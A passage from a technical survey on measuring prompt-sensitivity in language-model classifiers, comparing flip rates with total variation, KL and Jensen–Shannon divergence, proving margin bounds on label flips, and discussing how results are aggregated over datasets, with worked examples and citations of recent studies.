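Refusals and unreadable answers give no label to compare. Suppose a share u of pairs contains at least one such answer, and the flip rate among the remaining pairs is f. Dropping the incomplete pairs gives a reported flip rate of f, counting each as a flip gives (1 − u)f + u, and counting each as stable gives (1 − u)f.

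The treatment of parsing failures can change the flip rate substantially. Weng and colleagues ran Gemini-3-Flash on 300 items, but parsing failures left only 245 usable. If 8% of the usable items flipped, the flip rate would be 8% with the failures excluded, about 25% with them counted as flips, and about 6.5% with them counted as unchanged.

Tests commonly drop responses that the parser cannot read. *PSF-Med* (2026), a test of models that answer yes/no questions about medical images, excluded between 3.2% and 8.7% of responses for this reason. This is harmless if the failures are unrelated to the wording. But if a paraphrase causes the model to ramble or refuse, dropping the pair removes evidence of the sensitivity to wording that the test is meant to detect.

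Hanna and Feng's results show how one measure can count unmatched answers while another leaves them out. In one of their methods, a model wrote a free-text answer and a program matched it to an option by comparing the texts. The program failed to match many of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers on MMLU. Accuracy, which counted these as errors, was 15.1 points lower than with ordinary multiple-choice prompting. The flip rate, which used only the matched answers, was 2.1 points lower, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

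Invalid answers can instead get their own label, like the N/A class that Errica and colleagues add. A change from a valid label to N/A then counts as a flip, but giving N/A both times does not. Faghih and colleagues similarly label answers to factual questions "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". For Qwen-3 1.7B, the majority label differed from the original label on 89 of the 385 questions. Based on the reported rates, 44 of these were changes in correctness, and the other 45 were moves between "incorrect" and "not attempted", which a measure of correctness alone would have missed.

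The extra label can also make a model that seldom answers look stable. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, Qwen-2.5 7B did not attempt 97.1% of the original questions, and its majority label differed from the original label on 1.8%. GPT-4.1 attempted most of the questions, and its majority label differed on 13.9%.

Evaluators can reasonably treat a refusal as a label, because a user who gets an answer to one wording and a refusal to another has received different results. An unreadable answer may be only a formatting fault, so evaluators should count refusals and unreadable answers separately and report both counts.

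### What a flip hides

Even with valid answers and no ties, a flip shows only that the top label changed. In a classifier with two labels, a drop in the original top label's probability from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as one flip, and so does a drop from 0.99 to 0.49, even though the first could come from a trivial disturbance and the second reverses a nearly certain prediction.

*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) separates such cases for guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe. It groups texts by the model's original score and reports how often the label flips under paraphrase in each group. With the 8-billion-parameter version of LLaMA Guard v3, 83.3% of texts flipped when the original score was between 0.25 and 0.75, compared with 50.0% of texts confidently classified as unsafe and 0.25% of those confidently classified as safe. With the 8-billion-parameter Granite Guardian, 60.0% of the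 confidently unsafe texts flipped, more than the 23.6% of uncertain ones. The round figures of 50.0% and 60.0% suggest that the confidently unsafe groups were small, so those exact rates may not be reliable. Even so, a single flip rate for all texts would not have shown how much the groups differ.

A flip count also misses large changes in probability that don't change the predicted label. With two labels, a fall in the predicted label's probability from 0.99 to 0.51 scores 0, even though a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 scores 1. In the film-review example, paraphrase A lowers the probability of positive from 0.60 to 0.45 and raises that of negative from 0.10 to 0.20, but the flip indicator is 0 because positive is still the most likely label.

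## Measuring a shift in the predicted probabilities

A prediction shift is the distance between the predictive distributions for an input x and its variant x′ = T(x), whether or not the top label changes.

Write p(y) for the probability of label y given x, q(y) for its probability given x′, and y* for the correct label. Researchers commonly use these four measures, with sums running over all labels:

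- Total variation: TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(y) − q(y)|
- KL divergence: KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / q(y)]
- Jensen–Shannon divergence: JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = ½(p + q)
- Drop in log-probability: ln p(y*) − ln q(y*)

Total variation is the amount of probability that moves from some labels to others. KL divergence averages the log ratio of old to new probability, weighting each label by its original probability. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two. The log-probability drop depends only on the correct label's probability, so it is zero if two wrong labels swap probabilities.

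| Measure | Range | Symmetric | If the variant's probability for a label nears zero | Needs the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0 to 1 | Yes | Stays small if the original probability was small | No |
| KL divergence | 0 to infinity | No | Grows without limit | No |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0 to ln 2 (about 0.69 nats) | Yes | Stays finite | No |
| Log-probability drop | Minus to plus infinity | No, swapping the inputs reverses the sign | Grows without limit if that label is the correct one | Yes |

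For the film review, the measures give these values:

| Measure | Paraphrase A | Paraphrase B |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| KL divergence from the original (nats) | 0.057 | 0.090 |
| Jensen–Shannon (nats) | 0.015 | 0.023 |
| Log-probability drop (nats) | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Flip | 0 | 1 |

All four measures put B further from the original than A, but not by much, and only B changes the label.

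The value of Jensen–Shannon divergence depends on the base of the logarithm, so scores from different papers are comparable only if they use the same base. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 0 to 1, which is correct for base 2. In base 2, paraphrase A scores 0.021 instead of 0.015.

### Small probabilities

The measures disagree most when some label is very unlikely. Suppose a two-label classifier's probabilities go from (0.89, 0.11) to (0.99, 0.01). Total variation is 0.10, the same as for a move from (0.50, 0.50) to (0.40, 0.60). But KL divergence is 0.169 nats for the first move and 0.020 for the second, because it depends on the ratio of old to new probabilities, and in the first move one label's probability falls by a factor of eleven. KL divergence also depends on the direction of the move, and going from (0.99, 0.01) back to (0.89, 0.11) gives 0.081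 nats.

If the variant's probability is exactly zero, KL divergence is infinite. The usual fix is to set a minimum probability, called a floor. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) replaces anything below 10⁻¹² with that value when taking logarithms. The choice of floor can greatly affect the result. For a move from (0.95, 0.05) to (1, 0), a floor of 10⁻¹² gives a KL divergence of 1.18 nats, and a floor of 10⁻⁶ gives 0.49. Total variation is 0.05 either way, and Jensen–Shannon is about 0.018. A mean KL divergence over a dataset can therefore come mostly from a few near-zero probabilities.

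### What the distances detect

Yang and colleagues compared flip rates with KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence as ways of detecting the effect of an edit. In simulations where they set the effect size, Jensen–Shannon divergence detected moderate effects reliably, while the flip rate detected them hardly more often than its 5% false-alarm rate.

Another test used real text. Qwen3-32B classified 4,472 short biographies as describing professors or nurses, and the edit swapped the gendered words. Compared with a paraphrase that changed a similar share of the text, the swap raised the flip rate by only 0.7 percentage points and mean Jensen–Shannon divergence by 0.005 on the 0-to-1 scale. Both differences were statistically significant, but neither shows which label the swap favored. A regression on the log-odds showed that swapping a biography to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about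 0.5. Total variation, KL and Jensen–Shannon all discard the direction of a shift, so a study testing for a particular bias also needs a signed measure.

### "Confidence Without Cause"

In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) define a log-probability drop, a flip rate and a Jensen–Shannon measure. Their dataset has 155 families of physics problems. Each family contains four versions of one problem, which differ in a detail that a computer algebra system proves cannot affect the answer. In one family, the task is to find the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s, while the floor area of the laboratory varies from 10 to 80 m². Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 36 J every time, but the log-probability of that answer was 1.03 nats lower with the largest floor than with the smallest, which means its probability fell by a factor of 2.8.

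Their main measure is the largest drop from a fixed base version x₀ to any other version xⱼ:

S = maxⱼ [ln p(y*|x₀) − ln p(y*|xⱼ)].

To calculate it, they feed the model the tokens of the correct answer and record their probabilities. The pairwise flip rate is the share of the six pairs of versions in which the generated answers differ. They define the Jensen–Shannon measure as the mean divergence over the same six pairs, but do not compute it.

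They prefer the drop because it can be computed even when a program can't parse the model's reply, doesn't depend on sampling settings, and has a sign, so a rise in confidence doesn't count as sensitivity. They add that a Jensen–Shannon measure over open-ended answers would need approximations. For a classifier with a short list of labels, total variation and both divergences can also be computed directly from the probabilities, so of these reasons, only the sign still favours the drop.

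Mishra and colleagues call a family sensitive if S is at least 0.5 nats, a threshold they registered before training the detectors that make up the rest of the paper. Qwen2.5-7B was sensitive on 70 of 140 families (50.0%) and Llama-3.1-8B on 32 (22.9%). Only 25 families were sensitive for both. The largest effects came when the irrelevant number nearly matched the answer. One problem asks for a torque, correctly 6.928 N·m, and mentions the torque of an unconnected system:

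| Irrelevant torque | Qwen's answer | Log-probability of the correct answer | Drop from base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (base) | 13.86 | −45.53 | – |
| 6.9 | 6.84 | −55.56 | 10.03 |
| 10.0 | 8.0 | −45.00 | −0.53 |
| 14.0 | 8.0 | −46.47 | 0.94 |

Qwen's answers differed in five of the six pairs, so its flip rate is 0.83. Llama answered 8 on all four versions, so its flip rate is 0, but its largest drop was 2.00 nats. Both models were wrong on every version.

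This family also shows two weaknesses of the drop. First, the drop can be large even when the model had almost no chance of producing the scored text. Here, a log-probability of −45.53 means Qwen gave the text a probability of about 10⁻²⁰, and a fall from there barely changes total variation. Formatting may partly explain the low probability, since the scored text was "6.928 N*m" and Qwen writes "Answer: 6.84 N.m". Second, the drop depends on which version is the base. If the version with 6.9 had been the base, every drop would have been below −9 nats, and the family would have counted as stable.

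The choice of threshold also affects which inputs count as sensitive. The film review's largest drop is 0.41 nats, so by this rule it is not sensitive, even though paraphrase B changes its label.

### Several variants of one input

Taking the largest drop is one way to get a single score from several variants. Hiremath and Hiremath take an average instead. They define the distributional sensitivity of a model at an input x as

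S(x; ε) = E [D(p(·|x) ‖ p(·|x′))], with x′ drawn from Π(·|x).

Here D is any suitable divergence, and Π is the transformation distribution, the rule for drawing variants. Each variant must preserve the meaning of x and stay within a distance ε of it. In practice, one draws K variants and averages their divergences. If Π gives paraphrases A and B equal probability, the film review's sensitivity is 0.175 in total variation, or about 0.074 nats in KL divergence. If Π gives A a probability of 0.9 and B 0.1, total variation falls to 0.155 for the same model, so the score depends on both the model and Π.

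Hiremath and Hiremath use the average shift rather than the maximum because it can be estimated by sampling and describes typical behaviour, though they also use it in a theorem about worst-case error. They then subtract a multiple of the model's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty, to look for inputs where predictions move more than that uncertainty would suggest.

### Which outcomes to include

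Every distance above is computed over a list of possible outcomes. For a language model, this list can be the labels alone, the k most likely tokens, or the whole vocabulary, and the choice can greatly change the result.

If a variant halves the earlier raw probabilities of 0.48, 0.24 and 0.08 for the three sentiment labels, the renormalised probabilities don't change. Total variation is therefore zero over the labels, but at least 0.40 over the full vocabulary. When the labels hold little probability, total variation can instead be larger over the labels. If they start at 0.0048, 0.0024 and 0.0008, and the first two swap while nothing else changes, total variation is 0.30 over the labels and 0.0024 over the vocabulary. Both figures are correct, but scores computed over different sets of outcomes can't be compared.

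For a classifier that must choose a permitted label, the distribution renormalised over the permitted labels is usually the right one to compare, because it determines the prediction. Full-vocabulary distances also pick up changes of format, such as a shift from "positive" to "Positive". The total probability on the labels before renormalisation is also worth reporting, because it shows whether the labels were plausible continuations. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) does this for a classifier with the labels U (unsafe) and S (safe), keeping the full-vocabulary probabilities as a control.

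Renormalising also means dividing each label's probability by the sum over all the labels, or equivalently applying a softmax to the labels' raw scores. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) points out that some earlier work applied a softmax to the probabilities themselves. That turns 0.48, 0.24 and 0.08 into about 0.41, 0.32 and 0.27, and it turns very small probabilities into a nearly even split whatever their ratios, so a brittle model would look stable.

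When labels are several tokens long, the first token may not be enough to tell them apart. For example, the banking query labels "card_arrived" and "card_declined" begin the same way. In *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) arrange the labels as a tree that branches wherever their tokens differ. They then run the model at successive points along the branches to get a probability for each label.

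Commercial interfaces often limit evaluators to a list of the k most probable tokens. With full access to a model, the choice of k may matter little. Rizwan and colleagues compared a model before and after an edit to its weights by merging the two top-k lists and looking up every token in the merged list in both distributions. On one set of prompts, the mean total variation distance was 0.561 with k = 20 and 0.568 with k = 100. An evaluator can't do that lookup through an interface that returns only 20 tokens, and the list may omit a label.

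Researchers fill in missing probabilities in different ways. *MoVa* (2025), which classifies moral values with two labels, gives the chosen label a probability of 1 if the other is not in the top 20, so the other label gets exactly 0. If that other label had a probability of 0.002 for the original and is missing from the top 20 for the variant, KL divergence is infinite while total variation is 0.002. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) gives missing options a capped share of the leftover probability, and uses equal probabilities if no option has a usable value. This avoids zeros, but the fallback to equal probabilities can produce a large shift that comes from the rule and not from the model.

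### When the interface returns no probabilities

Many current models don't return probabilities. Google introduced them for Gemini on Vertex AI in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). But a user's post on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash don't return them, although the older 2.5 Flash does. A thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message stating that reasoning models don't support them. Claude doesn't return them either, so Yang and colleagues could not have used their divergences on it.

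Even when a reasoning model exposes probabilities, they may not be the ones an evaluator wants. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) notes that once a model has written out its reasoning, the probabilities of its answer are conditional on that reasoning. A model that has just written "so the review is positive" will give "positive" a probability near 1, whatever probability it would have given before reasoning.

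One substitute is to ask the same question many times, with random sampling on, and use the share of replies that name each label as its estimated probability. *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction* (2025) scores labels this way. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), estimates of next-token probabilities from 1, 4 and 16 samples gave correlations of 0.71, 0.85 and 0.92. That is good enough for ranking many texts, the purpose there, but measuring a shift on one input takes much more precision. Two samples of 20 replies from the film review's original distribution would differ by a total variation of about 0.16 on average, slightly more than the true shift for paraphrase A. A label with a probability of 0.10 would be missing from about 12% of such samples, so KL divergence is a poor choice for sampled frequencies.

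Another substitute, which *Mapping the Course* also tries, is to ask the model for its confidence in each label from 0 to 100. This needs far fewer calls, but the models Hanna and Feng tested mostly answered such requests in multiples of five, so small shifts would disappear or show up as five-point jumps. The stated number is also generated text, so a paraphrase may change either that number or the probabilities behind the label without changing the other.

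## When a shift in probabilities changes the predicted label

In the film-review example, paraphrase B's shift of 0.20 flips the label, but paraphrase A's shift of 0.15 does not. Whether a shift flips the label depends on its size, the original margin, and which labels gain the probability that the top label loses.

### The smallest shift that can cause a flip

A flip requires a total variation of at least half the original probability margin, as Felicio (2026) proves in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*. Let i be the top label for the original input and j the top label for the variant, with i ≠ j, and write δ for the original margin. The original runner-up is at least as probable as j, so

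δ ≤ p(i) − p(j).

For the variant, q(j) ≥ q(i), so adding q(j) − q(i) to the right-hand side can't make it smaller. Rearranged, this gives

δ ≤ [p(i) − q(i)] + [q(j) − p(j)].

The brackets hold how much probability i loses and how much j gains. Total variation is the sum of all the losses, which equals the sum of all the gains, so neither bracket can exceed it. Therefore δ ≤ 2·TV(p, q).

The film review's margin is 0.30, so flipping its label takes a shift of at least 0.15. Paraphrase B's shift of 0.20 is enough. Paraphrase A shifts exactly 0.15 of the probability but doesn't flip the label, because 0.10 of that goes to negative and only 0.05 to neutral. If all of it had gone to neutral, positive and neutral would have tied at 0.45.

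The same steps give a slightly stronger bound. Since q(j) − q(i) is at least the variant's margin δ′, a flip requires TV ≥ (δ + δ′)/2. For paraphrase B, this is (0.30 + 0.10)/2 = 0.20, which equals the observed shift.

A large shift doesn't guarantee a flip, as these two-label cases show:

| Original | Variant | Half the original margin | Total variation | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.90, 0.10) | (0.55, 0.45) | 0.40 | 0.35 | No |
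| (0.51, 0.49) | (0.49, 0.51) | 0.01 | 0.02 | Yes |
| (0.60, 0.40) | (0.80, 0.20) | 0.10 | 0.20 | No |

The shift from 0.60 to 0.80 is twice the minimum for a flip, but it doesn't cause one because it favors the label that is already on top. With two labels, any shift away from the top label that exceeds half the margin causes a flip. With three or more, such a shift may not cause a flip, because the lost probability can go to a label that remains well below the top label.

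### A bound for a whole dataset

The result for one input also limits the flip rate over many. Choose any positive number h, and let F(h) be the share of inputs whose original margin is below h. At worst, all of those inputs flip. An input with a margin of h or more can flip only if its total variation is at least h/2. If TV now stands for the mean over all inputs, the share of inputs that shift that far is at most 2·TV/h, because a larger share would push the mean above TV. (This step is Markov's inequality.) So

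flip rate ≤ F(h) + 2·TV/h.

Suppose the mean total variation is 0.02, 5% of inputs have margins below 0.2, and 10% have margins below 0.4. Setting h to 0.2 gives a limit of 0.05 + 0.20, or 25%. Setting it to 0.4 gives 0.10 + 0.10, or 20%. Both limits are valid, so the evaluator can use the lower one.

Even the lower limit is ten times the mean shift. The flip rate would reach it only if the shifts fell on the right inputs, in the right direction, and were barely large enough to flip each label. In Felicio's measurements, the typical flip rate was 16% of the bound.

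### Small disturbances

Suppose a small disturbance changes each label's raw score, before softmax, by about ε. The log-probability margin then changes by about ε, so an input's predicted label can flip only if its margin was about ε or less. If inputs are spread roughly evenly across margins near zero, the share that flips is proportional to ε.

Total variation is also proportional to ε, because each probability moves in proportion to the change in the scores. KL divergence has its minimum, zero, when nothing changes, and near a minimum a smooth curve rises with the square of the distance. For two labels at 0.50 each, moving 0.01 of probability from one to the other gives a KL divergence of 0.0002 nats, and moving 0.02 gives 0.0008. Doubling a small disturbance therefore doubles the flips and the total variation but quadruples KL, so flips grow only as the square root of KL.

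Felicio also explains why the flip rate and the mean total variation might be about equal. Take two labels, and let g be the log-probability margin, Δg its change, and ρ the share of inputs per nat of margin. A fall of size d flips every input with a margin between 0 and d, which is a share ρd. If margins fall as often as they rise, and by amounts unrelated to g, the flip rate is about

ρ · E|Δg| / 2.

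The top label's probability is σ(g) = 1/(1 + e^−g), and a small change in the margin moves it by σ(g)σ(−g)|Δg|. If ρ is the same for all margins up to several nats, the average change in probability over inputs is ρ · E|Δg| times the integral of σ(g)σ(−g) from zero to infinity, which is ½. The mean total variation is therefore also ρ · E|Δg| / 2, and the ratio of flips to total variation is one.

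Real models differ from this simple case in two ways. If inputs become rarer as the margin grows, less probability moves for the same number of flips, which raises the ratio. If there are more than two labels, probability also moves among labels that aren't close to ranking first, which lowers the ratio.

### Measurements on compressed models

Felicio tested these predictions on 802 altered copies of 19 open models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Most of the alterations reduced the memory or computation a model needs, for example by storing its weights with fewer bits, setting some weights to zero or removing layers. Others stored the model's cache of intermediate results less precisely, or added random noise to the weights. Felicio ran each altered copy and its original on the same text and compared their next-token probabilities at every position. The "label" was the most likely next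 token, and a flip was a position where the two models had different labels.

The median ratio of flips to total variation was 1.05, and the ratio fell between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. The two departures from the simple case nearly cancelled. The margin bound held at all 2.76 million flipped positions that Felicio checked.

KL divergence predicted the flip rate less reliably. The flip rate divided by the square root of mean KL ranged from 0.13 to 0.57 across models and texts, a factor of about four. Most of this variation arises because KL is averaged before the square root is taken. Suppose 100 inputs each have a KL divergence of 0.01, or one input has a divergence of 1 and the other 99 have none. The mean KL is 0.01 in both cases, but the mean of the square roots is 0.1 in the first and 0.01 in the second. Answers to school maths problems resemble the second case, since most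 of their tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence. The same mean KL therefore corresponded to fewer flips on these answers than on ordinary prose.

This matters when comparing published figures. Felicio took pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. When the pair came from different models and texts, the copy with the lower KL had more flips in 10.8% of cases, compared with 1.3% for total variation. Within one model and text, this happened with KL in only 0.2% of cases. The square-root rule worked up to about 0.25 nats, but above 1 nat there were about 1.2 times as many flips as it predicts.

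Felicio then registered predictions before collecting new data. The first set concerned Python code, with eight of the 19 models:

| Prediction | Models that met it |
|---|---|
| Flips grow as KL to a power between 0.459 and 0.578 | 8 of 8 |
| Median ratio of flips to total variation is between 0.76 and 1.29 | 8 of 8 |
| Mean total variation divided by the mean of √KL is between 0.44 and 0.51 | 4 of 8 |
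| Flips per √KL are within 15% of a forecast based on how unevenly KL is spread | 3 of 8 |
| Every kind of alteration is within 5.5% of a shared KL curve | 0 of 8 |

The allowed range for the ratio was wide and easy to meet, but the measured values spanned only 0.98 to 1.05. The test of a shared curve was strict, since only 38% of the original results would have passed it.

The other registered test showed that the ratio is fairly stable but not constant. It used three new models and included copies compressed with production software, whereas most of the main study used simulated compression. Of 38 such copies, 37 had a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29. But on code, the median ratio was 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo and 0.987 for Granite, both below the registered minimum of 0.99. Felicio had also required 90% of each model's copies to have a ratio in that range on each text. For Mistral-Nemo, 58% of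 copies did on code and 75% did on ordinary prose.

### Does the ratio hold for changes of wording?

Felicio disturbed weights and caches but did not change the wording of inputs. The margin bound and the dataset bound still apply to paraphrases, because they hold for any two distributions. The measured ratio may not carry over to paraphrases, because it depends on how the margins are distributed and how the disturbance changes them.

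Two invented datasets show how the margins affect the ratio of flip rate to mean total variation. In the first, every input starts at (0.90, 0.10) and every variant moves 0.05 of probability. The mean total variation is 0.05 and no labels flip, so the ratio is 0. In the second, every input starts at (0.51, 0.49), half of the variants move 0.05 towards the other label, and the rest move 0.05 away from it. The mean total variation is again 0.05, but half of the variants flip the label, so the ratio is 10. A classification dataset may not include the broad mix of margins found in next-token predictions over long texts.

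The direction of the change could also differ. In Felicio's copies, small margins fell about as often as they rose. Added text can instead push margins in a consistent way, as Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*. They asked models yes/no questions about images, with and without an unrelated passage after the question. Let m₀ be the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no" without the passage, and m the same quantity with it. For Qwen2-VL-2B, the results on four benchmarks lay close to straight lines,

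m ≈ a·m₀ + b,

with a between 0.56 and 0.62 and b between −1.61 and −1.13.

By itself, a slope below one pulls every probability towards 0.5 without crossing it, so it adds total variation but no flips. For example, a slope of 0.56 would lower a probability of 0.90 to 0.77. The negative b pushes answers towards "no". According to the fitted lines, an answer stayed "yes" only if its original probability of "yes" was at least 0.88 to 0.94, depending on the benchmark. The reported flip rates and changes in the share of "yes" answers imply that roughly nine in ten flips went from "yes" to "no". Such a push can raise or lower the ratio, depending on whether the answers near the boundary are mostly "yes" or mostly "no".

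Adding a passage changes the input more than paraphrasing it does, so this result doesn't show what the ratio would be for paraphrases. No published study appears to have measured that ratio. Yang and colleagues, for example, calculated flip rates and divergences under paraphrase, but not total variation.

The closest test is on spelling. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) made lightly and heavily edited versions of French items from seven classification and multiple-choice tasks by removing apostrophes or accents, or adding keyboard typos. Across six models, the light edits changed 3.2% to 7.7% of labels, and the heavy edits changed 4.5% to 11.5%.

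The study doesn't report total variation, but it reports the changes in mean confidence and in the mean probability of the correct answer. Mean total variation must be at least as large as either change, so dividing the flip rate by the larger change gives an upper limit on the ratio of flip rate to mean total variation. The limits range from 2.9 to 9.7, depending on the model and the strength of the edits, and are too loose to show whether the ratio is near one.

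Yu and colleagues confirm that most flips happen at small margins. They sorted each model's originally correct answers into four equal groups by margin. The group with the smallest margins contained between 63% and 97% of the changes from correct to incorrect, compared with the roughly 25% expected if flips were unrelated to margin. Uncertainty also helped predict flips under paraphrase in a medical model that reads chest X-rays. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) reports that setting aside the most uncertain fifth of that model's answers cut the flip rate from 12.1% to 5.7%.

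Models can rank differently by flip rate than by probability shift. Under the heavy French edits, Qwen3-32B flipped on 4.5% of items and Qwen3-14B on 4.9%. But the correct answer's log-probability fell more on average for Qwen3-32B (0.024 nats) than for Qwen3-14B (0.018 nats). The confidence intervals for the two drops overlap, so the difference in ranking may be due to chance.

### What a perturbation test adds to confidence

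If the margin largely determines which predictions flip, a perturbation test may add little information to the original probabilities. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) studies this for image classifiers, but it examines whether stable predictions are more likely to be correct rather than how brittle a classifier is.

They start from a margin bound in terms of raw scores. Let γ be the gap between the top two raw scores, and let Δ be the list of changes in all the scores. A flip requires

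γ ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖,

where ‖Δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For another label to overtake the top one, the changes in those two scores must add up to at least γ in absolute size. Two numbers a and b of fixed a² + b² have their largest sum when they are equal, which gives the factor √2.

Whether an edit flips the predicted label depends on the input's margin and on how the edit changes its scores. The margin is already known from the original scores, so a perturbation test can add information about which predictions are wrong only if correct and incorrect predictions with the same original scores respond differently to the edits.

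Kalita and Singh applied six mild edits to clean images, such as a two-degree rotation, slight blurring and JPEG compression, and gave each prediction a consistency score based on how well its label and confidence held up. They then measured the chance that a random correct prediction scores higher than a random incorrect one, where 0.5 is guessing. For convolutional networks with fixed, pretrained features, the consistency score reached 0.819. The top label's probability reached 0.876 with a single run of the model, while the consistency score took 8 to 15 times as much computing time. Among images with similar margins, the size of the score change hardly separated correct from incorrect predictions, reaching only 0.515.

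Averaging the probabilities over altered copies of an image worked better than measuring their disagreement. For networks trained directly on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, the average scored 0.939, compared with 0.920 for the original top probability.

The bound also lets a tester predict whether a new input's label is stable without altering that input. The tester records √2 times the largest score change for each of a set of unlabelled images, then picks a threshold that about 95% of these values stay below. A new image is certified if its margin exceeds the threshold. If the new images come from the same source as the old ones and undergo the same edits, the chance that an image is certified and still changes label is at most 5%. In 84 runs, the highest observed rate was 0.3%. However, the rule certified only 23% of images on average, and only 1.2% for convolutional networks on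 CIFAR-10. The proof doesn't require the inputs to be images, so a tester could apply the rule to a text classifier and a fixed way of generating paraphrases.

Consistency added information when something had made the classifier confidently wrong. On images with added noise, it detected errors better than the margin did, by 0.05 to 0.11. It scored 0.83 at separating clean images from images that an attacker had altered very slightly to cause mistakes. The top probability scored 0.37 on the same task, which is worse than guessing.

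These gains were hard to use in practice. Adding consistency to a combined score improved it by only 0.002 when the score was trained on other kinds of corruption and tested on noise. An attacker who knew about the check could also evade it by making the altered images stable, although only 6% to 9% of those attacks still changed the label.

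## Averages, pairs and worst cases over a dataset

The flip indicator and the distances between distributions each compare one input with one variant. A score for a whole dataset combines many such comparisons, and different ways of combining them can give very different scores for the same predictions.

The usual way is to take an average. Let d be any measure of how far apart two predictions are, and let Π be the transformation distribution. Brittleness over a dataset is then

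B(d, Π) = E [d(p(·|x), p(·|x′))], with x drawn from the dataset and x′ from Π(·|x).

B is the flip rate when d is the flip indicator, and the mean prediction shift when d is total variation. If the dataset contains only the film review and its two paraphrases are equally likely, the flip rate is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 and the mean shift is the 0.175 calculated earlier.

This formula averages over the variants of each item first, so every item counts equally. Some evaluators instead pool all the pairs, which gives more weight to items with more variants. Suppose one item has ten paraphrases and none of them flips the prediction, while another has two and both flip it. The average over items is 0.5, but the pooled rate is 2/12, or about 0.17.

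### The score depends on the transformation distribution

Romanou and colleagues grouped their edits by type, such as padding, which means adding spaces, quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt. For each group, they recorded how far accuracy fell under the most damaging edit, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Drop under padding (points) | Drop under paraphrasing (points) |
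|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.6 | 0.0 |

GPT-5 looks more robust than Qwen3-32B when the test uses padding, but less robust when it uses paraphrases. If padding and paraphrases get equal weight, the two models are almost equal, at 3.2 and 3.0 points.

The average also depends on which kinds of paraphrase are included. In *PSF-Med*, models that read chest X-rays changed their yes/no answers 6% to 8% of the time when the paraphrase only swapped in a synonym, such as "collapsed lung" for "pneumothorax". They changed their answers 10% to 15% of the time when the sentence structure changed, and 25% to 35% of the time when the question asked about a finding in a slightly different way, such as "Is there any sign of X?" for "Is there X?".

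The filter that removes bad variants is also part of Π. Faghih and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write paraphrases under randomly chosen instructions, such as reordering the clauses or using a formal tone. They dropped any paraphrase that shared at least 80% of its words with the original or failed a check of its meaning. They then measured how a stricter filter, which also required GPT-5 to approve each paraphrase, changed the share of GSM8K maths problems on which a model's majority answer differed from its original answer. The share fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, but only from 13.7% to 13.1% for Llama-3-8B. They concluded that their findings survived, which is right for weaker models. But much of the apparent brittleness of the strongest models may have come from paraphrases that a stricter judge rejects.

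Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that no single Π suits every use. Their default is 50% paraphrases, 30% small edits to words or punctuation, and 20% edits found by searching for changes that move the model's prediction. The searched edits depend on the model, so two models are tested on different variants, and part of the difference between their scores may come from the search.

### Original against variants, or all pairs

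The formula compares each variant with the original. An evaluator can also compare every pair of wordings, including pairs of variants. For the film review, paraphrases A and B have different top labels and a total variation of 0.15, which gives these scores:

| Aggregation | Flips | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Original against each variant, mean | 0.50 | 0.175 |
| All pairs of wordings, mean | 0.67 | 0.167 |
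| Original against the worst variant | 1 | 0.20 |

The first two rows can differ much more than this. Suppose an item has an original and ten variants, and all but one of the eleven wordings get the same label. If the exception is the original, every variant differs from it and the anchored flip rate is 1. If the exception is a variant, the anchored rate is 0.1. The all-pairs rate is 10/55, or 0.18, in both cases. It equals the average of the anchored rates when each wording is used in turn as the anchor.

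Anchoring makes sense when the original wording has a special status. *PSF-Med* anchors because a clinical protocol may contain a standard form of the question. Support tickets and reviews have no standard wording, so comparing all pairs is more natural. On 500 questions, *PSF-Med* found that its anchored measure and an all-pairs rate correlated at 0.94 and ranked the models the same way, so the choice may rarely change a ranking, though it does change the measured values.

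Faghih and colleagues use a close relative of the all-pairs rate. If P(l) is the share of an item's wordings that receive label l, their measure is

1 − Σ P(l)², where the sum runs over all labels.

This score is the chance that two wordings drawn at random get different labels. The same wording can be drawn twice, which lowers the score when there are few wordings. The film review scores 0.44, but would score 0.67 if the two wordings had to be different.

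Their other measure compares the original label with the majority label, so it misses disagreement confined to a minority of wordings. GPT-4.1's majority label differed from its original label on 3.1% of the GSM8K problems, but it gave at least two different labels on 15.1% of them. The 15.1% may be too low, because the count of items with several labels may leave out the original wording. For Qwen-3 0.6B on SimpleQA, the majority label differed from the original on 9.1% of items, but only 8.2% had several labels, which is impossible if both figures cover the same wordings.

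### The share of items with any flip

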